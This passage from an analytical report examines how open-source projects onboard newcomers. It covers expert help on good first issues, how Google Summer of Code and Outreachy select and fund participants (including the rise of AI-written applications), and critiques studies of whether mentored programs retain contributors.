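### How much a hidden trait could explain

Hao and colleagues also calculated *E-values*, which show how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away. An E-value of 2 means that the confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 2 with both the treatment and the outcome, after allowing for the recorded confounders. (A risk ratio of 2 means that something is twice as likely in one group as in another.)

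The E-values for maintainers' comments and reporters' experience reach 2.24, while those for the number of comments and their tone are mostly between 1.1 and 1.4. An E-value *E* converts to a risk ratio of *E*²/(2*E* − 1), so 2.24 corresponds to newcomers being 1.44 times as likely to stay. Values of 1.1 to 1.4 correspond to 1.01 to 1.09 times as likely, which a slight difference in newcomers' free time could produce.

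The researchers reply that a single E-value understates an effect that rises and then falls, because the rise and the fall cancel out. The point is fair, but it adds no evidence for the pattern. The results for maintainers' comments and reporters' experience are reasonably firm, but those for tone and the ideal number of comments are only suggestive.

Which project a newcomer picks may matter more than anything about the first issue. Ouf and colleagues found that projects with a social purpose retained contributors at 2.2 times the rate of other projects, although the people who choose such projects may be more committed from the start.

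### Who helps, and how quickly

Newcomers also get help after they open a pull request. In a follow-up to the 2020 research on good first issues, Tan and colleagues examined 48,402 closed good first issues from the 1% of projects that had labelled the most such issues, along with the comments on the issues and the resulting changes. They defined experts as the top 20% of a project's contributors by commits in the previous year, and newcomers as anyone with fewer than three commits.

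Experts commented on nearly 70% of the issues, and typically one expert left two comments. When an expert replied to a newcomer, half of the first replies came within 8.5 hours and a quarter within 42 minutes, but one in ten took more than 56 days. These times exclude newcomers who never got a reply, so the typical wait was longer than 8.5 hours. In the survey, newcomers rated getting no response and not knowing how to start as their hardest problems.

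Nobody assigns this kind of help, and who provides it varies between projects. The researchers mapped who had helped whom in 275 projects. In 36% of them, several experts worked together, and in nearly 30%, one expert helped most of the newcomers. In another 15%, several experts each helped their own group, and in the rest, newcomers got help from whichever of many experts replied. The arrangement made no detectable difference to whether newcomers solved the issues, but a project that relies on one expert would struggle to help newcomers if that person left.

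Much informal mentoring comes from people who aren't senior to the person they advise. In *Implicit Mentoring*, Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) searched 107,895 pull requests in 37 Apache projects for comments that gave advice and explained the reason for it, and found them on 27% of the pull requests. Half of the comments came from someone who had joined the project at least six months before the person they advised, about a third from someone who had joined at around the same time, and 16% from someone who had joined at least six months later. These figures cover all contributors, not just newcomers. The study didn't count comments that merely pointed out a missing test, whereas Tan and colleagues counted every comment from an expert.

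### Why 0.71 does not mean 71%

Tan and colleagues could identify who solved an issue only if a commit had closed it automatically, which left 3,875 issues. Their first model compares the 1,020 issues that newcomers solved with 1,020 of the 2,855 that experienced developers solved. In this model, expert involvement has a coefficient of 0.71. Their second model covers only the issues that newcomers solved and predicts whether the newcomer contributed again, as 524 did. Here expert involvement has a coefficient of −0.74, meaning it was associated with a lower chance of contributing again.

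The paper doesn't name the type of model, which determines what these numbers mean. It is almost certainly logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome in the software the study used. The second coefficient's standard error of 0.16 is also close to what logistic regression should give for 1,020 cases, and nearly twice what the main alternative, probit regression, would give.

Expert involvement was associated with twice the odds that a newcomer had solved the issue (odds ratio 2.0, margin of error 1.4 to 3.0) and about half the odds that the newcomer came back (0.48, margin of error 0.35 to 0.65). A logistic coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, so each odds ratio is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the coefficient. Such a ratio compares cases with and without a factor when all the other factors are identical, as Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024) explain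 in *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, which uses the same kind of model to test common advice for newcomers.

With an expert, newcomers' odds of success roughly doubled, though Tan and colleagues read the 0.71 as a 71% increase in success. The change in probability depends on the starting point. Newcomers solved 26% of the 3,875 issues. If that were the rate without an expert, the rate with one would be 42%, an increase of 60%. From a starting point of 50%, it would be 67%, an increase of 34%.

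"Success" is also misleading, because the model includes only solved issues and compares newcomers' fixes with those of experienced developers. Experienced developers can often fix a bug without discussion, but a newcomer's pull request needs a reviewer, whose comments then count as expert involvement. The newcomers' fixes may therefore have led to the expert comments, rather than the reverse.

The paper also defends mentoring by noting that an expert was involved with 64.4% of the newcomers who came back. This means little without the same figure for those who left. If the odds ratio of 0.48 also holds for the raw counts, an expert was involved with about 79% of those who left, and 46% of newcomers with expert involvement came back, compared with 64% of those without.

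### Does expert help put newcomers off?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar result. Developers who joined through its easy first bugs and mentored fixes were half as likely to become long-term members as those who joined without them. Mozilla attaches mentors to individual bugs, including some of the hardest, so this too concerns help with single tasks. (Dependence on mentors after longer programs, which Ouf and Guizani report, is a separate matter.)

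Timing probably explains only part of the conflict with Hao and colleagues. They counted comments made before the pull request, while Tan and colleagues also counted those made during review, when a string of corrections might discourage people. But *Does the First Response Matter for Future Contributions? (2021)*, which covers 2.8 million first pull requests, found that interaction was associated with more future contributions. Hao and colleagues' cut-off is also imprecise. If Mara asked a question halfway through her fix, Priya's answer would still count as coming before the pull request. For issues with no linked pull request, they counted every comment until the issue closed.

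A more likely explanation is that weaker newcomers drew more help. Someone who solves an issue alone probably knows the programming language already and has a use for the software. Tan and colleagues favour this explanation, and their model doesn't include newcomers' earlier experience. Hao and colleagues did adjust for it and found a positive effect, as this explanation predicts. In the 2023 data, newcomers who changed more files and wrote more comments were also somewhat more likely to return, which suggests that skill and willingness matter.

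Selection can also make help look more effective than it is. *Who Will Become a Long-Term Contributor?* reports that future long-term contributors were more active than other newcomers when they joined, and also received more attention. The 2026 data may therefore overstate the positive effect of help.

The samples differ as well. The 2023 data end in March 2021 and cover only labelled issues, and the retention model uses only the 1,020 of these that newcomers solved and a commit closed automatically. Tan and colleagues counted any further contribution as retention, which is also the loosest minimum that Hao and colleagues tried, so the definition of retention does not explain the different results.

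The retention model also fits poorly. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much a model improves on predicting the same probability for everyone, is 0.05, compared with 0.29 for the model of who solved the issue. The −0.74 coefficient is more than four standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the model leaves out most of what decides whether newcomers return, and unrecorded ability could easily account for the coefficient.

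So the negative result is not a good reason to withhold help. A maintainer with ten spare minutes should probably use them to answer the open questions on a beginner issue before anyone starts work, so that whoever takes the task has the answers, including newcomers who would never have asked.

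## How do Google Summer of Code and Outreachy choose, pay and guide newcomers?

Mentored programs make specific people responsible for helping newcomers, who on an ordinary first issue depend on whoever replies. Google Summer of Code (GSoC), which Google has run since 2005, is open to students and other beginners, while Outreachy is for people who face under-representation or bias in the technology industry. In 2026 GSoC had room for only about one applicant in 13, and AI-written applications had made it harder for mentors to tell who could do the work. Outreachy's main problem is that it can no longer pay for interns out of its own funds.

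### A year of Google Summer of Code

Open-source organizations apply first to be hosts, and Google (2026) took their applications between January 19 and February 3. A host needed an active project at least 18 months old, software released under a recognised open-source licence, at least two mentors and a list of project ideas. Google chose 185 hosts, one of which had dropped out by the end of April. In *GSoC 2026 Organization Applications now open (closing Feb 3 1800UTC)*, Google advised hosts to describe each project idea in three to six sentences and to say whether they allow AI tools.

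To join Google Summer of Code, newcomers must be at least 18 and either students or beginners. Google's *Introducing the 185 Organizations for GSoC 2026* (2026) defines a beginner as someone with less than two years of open-source experience. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person who has opened fewer than ten issues or pull requests also counts as a beginner, so Mara would still qualify after her four-line fix. People may take part at most twice.

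Applicants had from March 16 to March 31 to send up to three proposals, each with goals, a method and a timetable. Mentors then read the proposals and chose. Google's *The Journey Begins* (2026) reports that 15,245 people sent 23,371 proposals, and 1,141 applicants (7.5%) got a place. The average host received 127 proposals and took six people. At 15 minutes a proposal, reading them would take about 32 hours, not counting any time spent talking to applicants.

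The first three and a half weeks, from May 1, are for "community bonding", when newcomers meet the project's members, install its tools and learn their way around the code. The program's organisers, in a message included in the Eclipse Foundation's *GSoC next steps*, asked mentors to let each newcomer watch someone at work at least once, and to talk with the newcomer at least twice a week once coding began. Community bonding is also a trial period, when hosts can remove people who turn out to lack basic skills. If hosts reported a problem by May 9, Google might let them replace the newcomer.

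Coding began on May 25. Projects take roughly 90, 175 or 350 hours, usually over 12 weeks, though mentor and newcomer can agree on as many as 22 weeks for the larger ones. Newcomers must pass a midterm and a final evaluation, and Google pays part of the stipend after each. The amount depends on the project's size and the newcomer's country. Opportunities Corners' *Google Summer of Code 2026 (GSoC) $1650 to $6600 Stipend*, a listing for applicants, gives $750 to $1,650 for a small project and $3,000 to $6,600 for a large one. Hosts receive a small payment for each newcomer.

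GSoC pays newcomers who pass even if the host never uses their code, so completing the program means only that a mentor was satisfied with the work.

### A round of Outreachy

Outreachy runs two rounds a year. In the current one, internships run from December 7, 2026 to March 8, 2027. Applicants had one week in August to send short essays about how their group is under-represented in their country's technology industry and what discrimination they face there. Outreachy has no fixed list of eligible groups. Of the former interns in its 2019 survey, 92% were women and 64% were people of colour.

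Outreachy interns must be free for 30 hours a week. The program accepts each person only once and turns away anyone who has ever been in GSoC, including those who didn't finish. GSoC's rules contain no matching ban, so someone who qualifies for both can keep both options open by trying Outreachy first.

Outreachy applicants whose essays succeed spend four weeks doing small tasks for one or two of the projects on offer. In this round, that period ran from October 12 to November 9. The tasks can involve programming, design, documentation or research, depending on the project. Applicants must record at least one contribution before they can submit a final application. Mentors answer questions, review the work and pick the strongest applicant for each project.

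Every Outreachy intern gets $7,000 for 13 weeks, or about $18 an hour. That is close to the highest Google Summer of Code rate of $19 and about twice that program's lowest. Outreachy pays in stages. For the May 2026 cohort, it scheduled $3,000 for mid-July, after two rounds of feedback.

| | GSoC 2026 | Outreachy, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Students and open-source beginners | People facing under-representation or bias |
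| How mentors choose | Written proposals, often with early contributions | Required contributions and a final application |
| Working time | 90 to 350 hours | About 390 hours |
| Stipend | $750 to $6,600 | $7,000 |
| Who funds it | Google | Mostly hosts and their sponsors |
| Size | 1,141 newcomers, 184 hosts | 16 projects, 10 hosts |

### Outreachy's money

Outreachy normally expects a host to find the money for at least one intern, and Outreachy (2024) put the cost at $8,000 per intern. For a while, Outreachy could itself pay for interns at humanitarian and open-science projects, using grants from the Ford Foundation and others that Sandler (2021) announced in *Outreachy's Grant Funding*. By August 2024, donations from every kind of source had fallen. Outreachy's *Call for June 2025 mentoring communities* (2025) told hosts that the general fund could no longer pay for any interns, and its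 *Call for May 2026 mentoring communities* (2026) said the same.

Projects without a sponsor have had to drop out. OpenStack, which makes software for running data centres, missed the December 2024 round because it had no sponsor, according to messages in *Looking for sponsors for Outreachy 2025* (Faulkner, 2025). It was listed again in December 2026. Software Freedom Conservancy, the nonprofit that hosts Outreachy, counted 58 interns in the December 2023 round and 35 in May 2024. The December 2025 round had 21.

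According to the *Call for December 2025 mentoring communities* (2025), Outreachy's staff asked mentors in July 2025 whether to drop the December round or offer interns less in each round. Outreachy kept both rounds. The December 2025 interns were the first without the usual group chats and regular assignments, and would write three reports instead, according to an organiser's report, Outreachy (2025). Interns still have their mentors, but a single mentor can't easily replace the chance to meet other newcomers in the chats.

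The current round has 16 projects, though the applicant guide still lists "over 60" as typical. The hosts include the Linux kernel, Git, Debian, Rust and Wikimedia, all large or well established. A small project like Mara's photo sorter might have mentors and good tasks but would struggle to raise $8,000.

### The unpaid test before selection

Unlike an essay, Outreachy's required contribution shows mentors whether an applicant can install the project, follow instructions and respond to criticism. It also teaches applicants the tools, so even those who don't get a place leave with some experience and perhaps a merged change.

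But the work is unpaid, and most applicants need five to ten days for their first contribution. If ten people each spend a week competing for one internship, nine get no stipend. People with jobs, children or unreliable internet access find it hardest to spare the time, and Outreachy's intended applicants probably include many of them. Mentors also closed eight of the 16 projects in the current round to new applicants before the deadline, so someone who could only start in the third week had half as many to choose from. According to Outreachy, closing early typically means that a project's mentors already have many promising applicants.

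GSoC has no such rule for the whole program, but some hosts set their own entry tasks, and Google tells applicants that contributing early is "HUGE for getting accepted". In 2025, according to Google, 66% of applicants had no open-source experience, but only 43% of the people accepted had never contributed before. If both figures use the same definition, about 5% of complete beginners got a place, compared with 14% of everyone else, which is consistent with Google's advice. Part of the gap must come from ability, since people with experience tend to write better proposals and code. Some of that experience may also be a few pull requests made to get into GSoC.

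Mentors disagree about whether this is a problem. In Mathesar's *Proposal phase GSoC summit session minutes*, one mentor argues that people who don't succeed before the program won't succeed during it. Another worries that the effort intimidates good people. A third won't take anyone who has already spent six months in the community, because the program is meant for newcomers.

One mentor also said that the people they select this way do very well, though choosing strong applicants could by itself explain this. Testing applicants first is still a sensible way to use scarce mentoring time.

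A shorter test would keep most of the benefit. Hosts could cap the task at, say, five hours, keep it open for the whole application period, and judge applicants on how they respond to a review rather than how much they produce. Outreachy requires only one contribution but tells applicants that the strongest make several, which encourages those with spare time to keep contributing.

### Why students join, and why mentors put up with it

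Projects hope that newcomers will stay, but many students have other goals. For *Google Summer of Code* (2019), Silva, Wiese and colleagues surveyed 141 people who took part in the program between 2010 and 2015 and interviewed ten of them. They asked participants whether they would still have joined GSoC without one of its benefits, such as the stipend or the technical challenge. About 44% said they would not have joined if they couldn't put the program on their CV.

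Only one student took part purely for their career, and 84% of those who needed the CV line also needed the technical challenge. The researchers conclude that students want an enriching experience and not necessarily a long-term role in the project, though a small number did see continuing to contribute as essential.

The 44% may be somewhat high. The researchers found email addresses partly through CVs and blogs that mentioned GSoC, so they were more likely to reach people who advertised having done it. Only 14% of those they emailed replied. The respondents are also from a decade ago, but most GSoC participants are still students (89% of those accepted in 2025), so there is no strong reason to think motives have changed completely.

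Mentors are volunteers, and many gain no long-term contributor from the work. *Understanding Mentors' Engagement in OSS Communities via Google Summer of Code* (2023), which combined online data with a survey and interviews, found that they mentor mainly because they find it rewarding in itself. Some also want to publicise their project or keep it going. They mostly gain satisfaction, new skills and recognition from their peers. The study lists 41 challenges that mentors face during the program, although some mentors found a few of these useful. For example, a student who thinks differently can bring a new perspective. Mentors also rejected a few of the strategies that Google's administrators recommend.

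This arrangement lasts only as long as people find mentoring rewarding. In 2025, almost two-thirds of GSoC mentors had done it for at least four years, so the program depends heavily on people coming back.

### When a polished proposal stopped meaning much

A proposal used to be decent evidence about an applicant, because writing one required reading the code and making a plan. In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe what happened once applicants could generate proposals with AI. They screened every thread on the GSoC mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. All the threads they found about AI's effect on mentoring date from March 2025 or later.

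One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's reply, "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then discovered that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Entry tasks no longer helped much to tell candidates apart either, so mentors had to meet more applicants. One mentor estimated that, after selection, changes made with AI took 20% or 30% longer to review.

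These accounts come from mentors, not newcomers, and people with complaints are more likely to write to a mailing list. But some interviewees were enthusiastic about the AI tools. One said that AI summaries of pull requests helped with managing time, and another that newcomers could get feedback without waiting for a human, although the tools didn't help mentors judge what newcomers understood. Three of the paper's authors work at Google, including two who run GSoC, and they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the program's problems.

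In 2025, 15,240 people applied to Google Summer of Code, more than twice the previous record. AI probably helped, but the number of people who registered, which takes no proposal, also more than doubled, so interest in the program must have grown too. In 2026 there were just five more applicants and 188 fewer proposals. Google called the 2026 proposal total a record, but its own figure for 2025 is higher. Since proposals didn't rise in 2026, that year's complaints are about quality and about pull requests from people hoping to impress a host, which these totals don't count. In a message forwarded by Maria Teresa in *GSoC Community Discussion*, Google's organisers mention a host that turned off GitHub for a few days because too many pull requests were arriving.

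Hosts' experiences varied. One organization in the interviews left GSoC because it couldn't keep up with the extra work from AI. Another sat out a cycle because it had too few mentors, which may or may not have been related to AI. The Rust project received 96 proposals in 2026, 50% more than the year before, and found the AI-written ones manageable, according to Pipeline Mag's *Google Summer of Code's AI Rules Decide Who Checks the Mentees* (2026), an AI-generated article that quotes the project's announcement.

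### Rules that mentors can check

Google lets each host organization set its own rules on AI use. Its *Guidance for GSoC Contributors using AI tooling in GSoC 2026* warns applicants that some organizations forbid AI even for writing proposals, while others only refuse AI-generated code. The organisers seem to have been firmer in private. In *GSoC Discussion on how to handle PR generated by AI and spam*, peter.st..., who joined a video call with about 85 participants, reported that Google's representative advised them not to accept AI-generated work, and that nobody on the call had yet seen a good pull request made by AI.

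Host projects have different rules on using AI. VideoLAN, which makes the VLC media player, rejects applicants whose proposals or entry tasks show signs of AI generation, as Pipeline Mag reports. SW360, a tool for tracking software components, lets applicants use AI to format a proposal but not to write all of it. Jenkins' *Google Summer of Code (GSoC)* permits using AI to understand the code and polish text. The note-taking project Joplin accepts AI-assisted contributions but wants a section at the top explaining what the AI did, according to its *Policy on AI-Assisted Contributions during GSoC 2026 (Draft)*.

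Outreachy bans applicants from using AI on their first essays, even for polishing. It explains that reviewers don't grade grammar or style, and that AI tends to remove the personal details they are looking for. Each mentor decides whether to allow AI for contributions, but Outreachy won't accept applicants who submit unedited AI output that they can't explain or correct.

Bans on AI use are as hard to enforce here as on beginner issues. One interviewee whose project has a strict ban found it "next to impossible" to attribute work to AI with confidence, and acts only on definitive proof. A weakness of disclosure rules is that applicants who disclose AI use invite closer checking, which others may avoid by saying nothing.

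Xing and colleagues prefer rules that test understanding, with mentors asking newcomers why they solved the problem this way and how they tested the solution, which also teaches them. The argument is good, but the researchers didn't compare results between organizations, so they haven't shown that such rules work better. The questions need to be asked live, because when one mentor asked contributors during a review why they had made a change, the answers were AI-generated too. A host with six places could talk to 12 people for 20 minutes each in four hours, far less time than it takes to read 127 proposals.

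Choosing the 12 is the hard part. Google's *How to avoid, identify, and quickly sort through AI generated contributor proposals* recommends that hosts make applicants join the project's chat and discard proposals from anyone who hasn't. This is quick and takes applicants little effort. Other hosts now rely on months of earlier contributions, which are harder to fake than a proposal, but which real beginners don't have. If more hosts do this, AI will have made GSoC less open to the people it was meant for, including those who never use AI.

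The Linux Foundation's LFX Mentorship also offers a stipend, a mentor and a set project. Mentors in the Open Source Research Experience (OSRE) at the University of California, Santa Cruz judge applicants on their full history of contributions, according to UCSC OSPO's *General AI Use Policy for Contributions to OSRE Affiliated Projects*. The organisers of GirlScript Summer of Code decided that banning AI would be impractical, so they ask participants not to submit code they can't explain (GSSoC, 2026).

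GSoC will probably change. In May 2026 its organisers told mentors that the "current mechanics are not sustainable" and announced a survey and a discussion about next steps. One easy step would be to limit each applicant to a single proposal, which would have cut the number of proposals in 2026 by about a third. This limit would not reduce the number of pull requests. For those, some mentors on the video call suggested a "one shot policy" so that applicants would think hard before sending anything. That would save mentors time, but a newcomer's first pull request often needs the most correction, and a second attempt shows whether they learned from it.

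## Do mentored programs yield usable code and lasting contributors?

Most projects that take in newcomers through a mentored program merge at least some of the newcomers' code, but most newcomers leave soon after the program ends. In the broadest study of Google Summer of Code (GSoC), about 40% of students were still contributing a month after the program ended and about 15% after a year. It is much less certain whether mentored programs keep anyone who would otherwise have left. The one study with a matched comparison group reports longer stays for people who join through programs and events, but some of its figures contradict each other.

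### Most projects merge something

*Students' Engagement in Open Source Projects* (Silva, Wiese and colleagues, 2017) traced students from the 2013, 2014 and 2015 programs. Google published the names of students and hosts but not who worked on which project, so the researchers searched by hand for the projects of a random sample of 866 of the 3,107 students. They found the projects of 406 students and matched 367 of those students to a username in the project's records.

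About 82% of the projects had merged at least one commit from a student, according to the paper's abstract, though the results section gives 87%. Counting only newcomers, the share was 54%. Newcomers were students who had not been in GSoC before and who made their first commit to the project after Google announced that year's hosts, 10 to 12 weeks before the program began.

During the program, 59% of students had at least one commit merged, which is a low bar for three months of paid work. Afterwards, 44% had code merged. Students who took part in only one year made 97 commits on average, 64 of which were merged.

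These figures could be too low or too high. The researchers found no commits during the program for 27% of the students, which probably means they missed some work, since mentors should have failed anyone who did nothing. They also recognised merged work by each commit's identifier, which changes if a maintainer combines several commits into one before merging. But they could not trace 499 of the 866 students, and those who abandoned their projects were presumably harder to find.

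Merged code may also be of little use, and Silva and colleagues did not judge how important it was. They do quote LibreOffice, which said that GSoC gets work done that volunteers would find difficult. They also cite interviews by Trainer and colleagues about BioPython, a set of software tools for biologists. The program added features to BioPython, and the students learned new skills and used the experience to advance their careers. Debian, which makes a version of the Linux operating system, was less enthusiastic and skipped the 2017 program, partly because its project list was weak and some of its usual mentors showed signs of "GSoC fatigue".

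Better evidence on quality comes from a shorter kind of training. For *Onboarding vs. diversity, productivity and quality* (2021), Foundjem, Eghan and Adams observed 72 new contributors at an OpenStack onboarding event and compared the records of contributors with and without such training. Trained contributors made their first commit sooner, had more of their changes accepted and introduced fewer bugs. But people who sign up for training are probably more careful already, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

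### How many stay after the stipend ends

Silva and colleagues also measured how long students kept committing to the same project after GSoC officially ended. The shares below are calculated from the number of students they still counted as active at each point.

| Time since the program ended | Newcomers (307) | Students with earlier involvement (60) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43% | 47% |
| 90 days | 36% | 40% |
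| 180 days | 26% | 35% |
| 365 days | 16% | 25% |

The two groups look quite different after a year, but only 60 students had earlier involvement, and a gap this size could easily be due to chance (the p-value for the two curves is 0.19). The study therefore didn't detect an effect of experience, but there may still be one.

The definition of staying is generous. It uses the date of the last commit, so a student who disappears for a year and then makes one small fix counts as having stayed for that year. It also counts students who submitted their project late or returned for another paid summer. Even so, 45% of newcomers made no commits after the program's last day. Of all the lines that students added or removed, nearly three-quarters date from the program and 17% from afterwards.

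About 26% of the 2013 newcomers and 21% of the 2014 newcomers were still active after a year, but only 4% of the 2015 group were. The researchers had no firm explanation. They may have collected their data too soon after the 2015 program, which could explain the whole drop, but retention may also have fallen.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how many of these students would have contributed anyway. Some clearly meant to, since about 23% of newcomers had started committing before they knew whether they had been accepted. Many were probably trying to impress the mentors, but even so, they showed more initiative than most newcomers.

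Smaller studies have looked at who stays. Schilling and colleagues studied former GSoC students at KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux. Silva and colleagues report that, in this study, students with at least four commits were considerably more likely to stay. Verussa's *A influência do pagamento de bolsas de curto prazo na retenção* (2016) reports that students in the same study with more advanced degrees did not stay longer. If this holds elsewhere, mentors who want people to stay should pay more attention to an applicant's code than to their education. Verussa's own study of LibreOffice's 2013 students concluded that the stipend helped bring people in but was not enough to keep them.

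Trainer and colleagues studied 22 GSoC projects in scientific software and found that four of the 22 students (18%) later became mentors. Verussa cites the same 18% as the share who stayed in the project, which is a different outcome. In a larger sample, Silva and colleagues found that 12 of 367 students (3%) had become mentors. This is an undercount, because the records they checked ended in 2015, before that year's students could mentor.

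### A comparison with people who came on their own

Ouf and Guizani tried to supply the missing comparison. They identified 2,001 people who first contributed to one of 330 projects through a program or a contribution drive: 739 through GSoC, 170 through LFX Mentorship, 516 through Hacktoberfest and 576 through 24 Pull Requests, a drive held each December. They matched each person with a newcomer to the same project who had come without a program or drive and made between half and one and a half times as many commits.

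| How people joined | Number | Became core contributors | Median stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any program or drive | 2,001 | 12.1% | 8.2 months |
| Mentored program | 909 | 14.0% | 5.9 months |
| Contribution drive | 1,092 | 10.6% | 9.8 months, but only for those who continued after the drive |
| On their own (matched) | 2,001 | 9.6% | 4.8 months |

People who joined through an event and became core contributors also did so faster, in a median of 7.5 months compared with 9.0 for those who joined alone. At any given time, people who joined through an event were 38% less likely to leave than those who joined alone (hazard ratio 0.62).

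If the events caused the whole difference in core contributors, projects would gain one extra core contributor for every 40 people who joined through them. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the mentored programs. The rate for drives is only one percentage point above the rate for people who came alone, which could easily be chance. For mentored newcomers, the difference is 4.4 points, or one extra core contributor for every 23 people. At that rate, the average GSoC host, which took six people in 2026, would gain one about every four years. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the paper doesn't report separate results for the people matched with the mentored newcomers.

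Mentored newcomers stayed for a median of 5.9 months and drive entrants for 9.8, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The first covers everyone who came through a mentored program, while the second covers only the minority of drive entrants who kept contributing after the drive. Ouf and Guizani call the difference the mentorship paradox, and suggest that some newcomers come to depend on their mentors and leave once the support ends.

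This difference could create the paradox on its own. Suppose ten people join Mara's photo-sorting project through a drive. Seven leave within a month, and the others stay for 8, 10 and 12 months. The median stay is 10 months for the three who continued but less than one month for all ten. The researchers admit that this difference partly explains the gap. It may well explain the whole gap, since they have no figure for all drive entrants and did not measure how much anyone relied on a mentor. Their advice to give newcomers continuing tasks and occasional check-ins after a program is sensible, but the study doesn't test it.

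### Matching on something the program changes

Newcomers should be matched with people who resembled them before the program started, but the study matches them by number of commits, which is partly a result of the program. Suppose a mentored program leads Mara to make 40 commits when she would have made five on her own. The study would compare her with someone who made between 20 and 60 commits without a mentor or a stipend, and that person was probably more motivated than Mara. This matching understates the program's benefit.

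It also makes the core-contributor result hard to interpret. Whether someone counts as a core contributor depends on all of a project's commits so far, so 30 commits may be enough when the project is young but not when it is ten years old. The researchers' listed matching criteria don't include the date of joining. If event entrants tended to join earlier in a project's life than their matches, they would reach the core more often without doing more work.

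Other choices in the study's design make the events look better. The three-commit minimum excludes anyone who fixes one typo for Hacktoberfest and leaves. It also excludes people who come on their own and leave after one commit, but a drive that rewards quick contributions probably attracts more people who leave that early. The results therefore describe newcomers who had already shown some persistence, and a project can't use them to estimate how many of the people arriving through a drive will stay.

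The researchers also excluded potential matches who were active "during event windows", presumably to keep event participants out of the comparison group. The paper doesn't specify whether these windows are the dates of one year's event or of every year's. If they cover every year's, the rule excluded anyone who worked through a summer, an October or a December, including many of the people who stay longest.

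The results also depend on how staying is measured. The study counts anyone who takes a break of more than five months as having left, even if they later return. But when the researchers measured the time from first to last recorded activity, people who had come on their own had the longest spans. Most of them also worked on and off during their first 12 weeks. Someone who fixes a few bugs every winter for five years would have a short stay by the first measure and a long one by the second. People who come alone may be more likely than event entrants to return after a break, but less likely to contribute without one.

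### Figures that can't all be right

The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between 12.1% and 9.6%, but with 2,001 people in each group, the correct value is about 0.01. If event entrants and their matches were equally likely to join the core, chance would produce a gap at least this large about once in 100 studies, whereas the reported value implies less than once in 1,000. A test that accounted for the matched pairs could give a lower value, but the paper reports an ordinary chi-squared test, which ignores the pairing. For mentored programs against drives, the p-value should be about 0.02 rather than the reported 0.012. Both corrected values are still below the usual threshold of 0.05, though the evidence is weaker than reported.

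The number of core contributors is a bigger problem. Ouf and Guizani also sorted 3,509 of the 4,002 people by how they worked in their first 12 weeks and reported how many in each category became core contributors.

| Pattern in the first 12 weeks | People | Became core contributors | Implied number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early burst that faded | 1,184 | 21.4% | 253 |
| On and off | 1,251 | 24.5% | 306 |
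| Steady | 1,074 | 23.7% | 255 |
| Total | 3,509 | 23.2% | 814 |

But the rates for event entrants and their matches imply only about 434 core contributors among all 4,002 people. A subset can't contain almost twice as many core contributors as the full sample. The two analyses may have used different definitions of the core, but the paper gives only one definition and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

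The median stay of 8.2 months for event entrants has a similar problem. Half of the 909 mentored newcomers had left by 5.9 months, so at most about 455 could still be active at 8.2 months. For half of all 2,001 event entrants to be active then, at least 546 of the 1,092 drive entrants, or half, would also have to be active. But the paper says only a minority of them continued even past the end of the drive.

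The most likely explanation is that the 8.2-month figure, like the 9.8-month one, leaves out drive entrants who quit early. If the figure for people who came alone includes those who quit early, the main comparison is unfair. It is safer to compare the 5.9 months for mentored newcomers with the 4.8 months for people who came alone. That difference of about one month is small, given that the typical program runs for three months and pays its participants.

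The findings on work patterns are also unreliable. The abstract for Ouf and Guizani's conference talk reports that 77.6% of people who came on their own began with a burst of activity that faded. The full paper gives 24% for that pattern and reports that 57% worked on and off. Its conclusion says that people who worked steadily stayed longest, at a median of 13 months, but its results give 14 months for people who worked on and off. These findings therefore give maintainers no good reason to worry about a newcomer who skips a week.

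The researchers have published their data and scripts, so someone could probably resolve these contradictions fairly quickly. Until then, the study is weak evidence that mentored newcomers become core contributors somewhat more often, and it provides very little evidence of how much longer they stay.

### Why Mozilla found the opposite

As mentioned in the discussion of single issues, *Do Onboarding Programs Work?* (Labuschagne and Holmes, 2015) found that Mozilla developers who joined through easy first bugs and mentored fixes were half as likely to become long-term members as those who did not. It also notes that such efforts are expensive to organise and staff.

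This doesn't contradict the GSoC results as directly as it seems to, because the programs and the comparisons are so different.

| | Silva and colleagues | Ouf and Guizani | Labuschagne and Holmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | GSoC | GSoC, LFX Mentorship and two drives | Mozilla's first bugs and mentoring |
| Compared with | Nobody outside GSoC | Newcomers to the same project with similar numbers of commits | Developers who joined Mozilla without this help |
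| Measure of staying | Last commit after the program | No gap of more than five months | Becoming a long-term community member |
| Result | About 15% after a year | Median of 8.2 months against 4.8 | Half as likely |

Selection alone could explain both the GSoC and Mozilla results. GSoC mentors choose few applicants, often after seeing their code, so their newcomers should be more skilled and motivated than average. Anyone can take one of Mozilla's easy bugs, and the people who do are more likely to need help. If some of the developers who joined without help were paid to work on Firefox, the comparison would be even more skewed.

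Mozilla's result still matters for Mozilla because lasting membership was one of its aims. According to its guidelines, working on a mentored bug should be the start of a long-term relationship. The efforts did not raise participants' long-term involvement to the level of developers who came without help. But they may have helped some people who would have given up after a day to stay for a few months, and comparing participants with more confident developers wouldn't show this.

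### What Outreachy's 80% means

Outreachy reports far better results. In a keynote at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference, Outreachy (2024) said that 96% of its interns complete their internships and that 80% of past interns still contribute to free software.

The completion rate is credible, and recent rounds match it. Outreachy counted 25 of 26 internships (96.15%) in the June 2025 round as successful. It reported that all 21 interns in the following round finished, one of them after a one-week extension. But the organisers said in the keynote that they extend internships when people fall ill or have family problems, because they care more about interns learning than about getting a particular project done. The completion rate is therefore little evidence of whether the code is usable.

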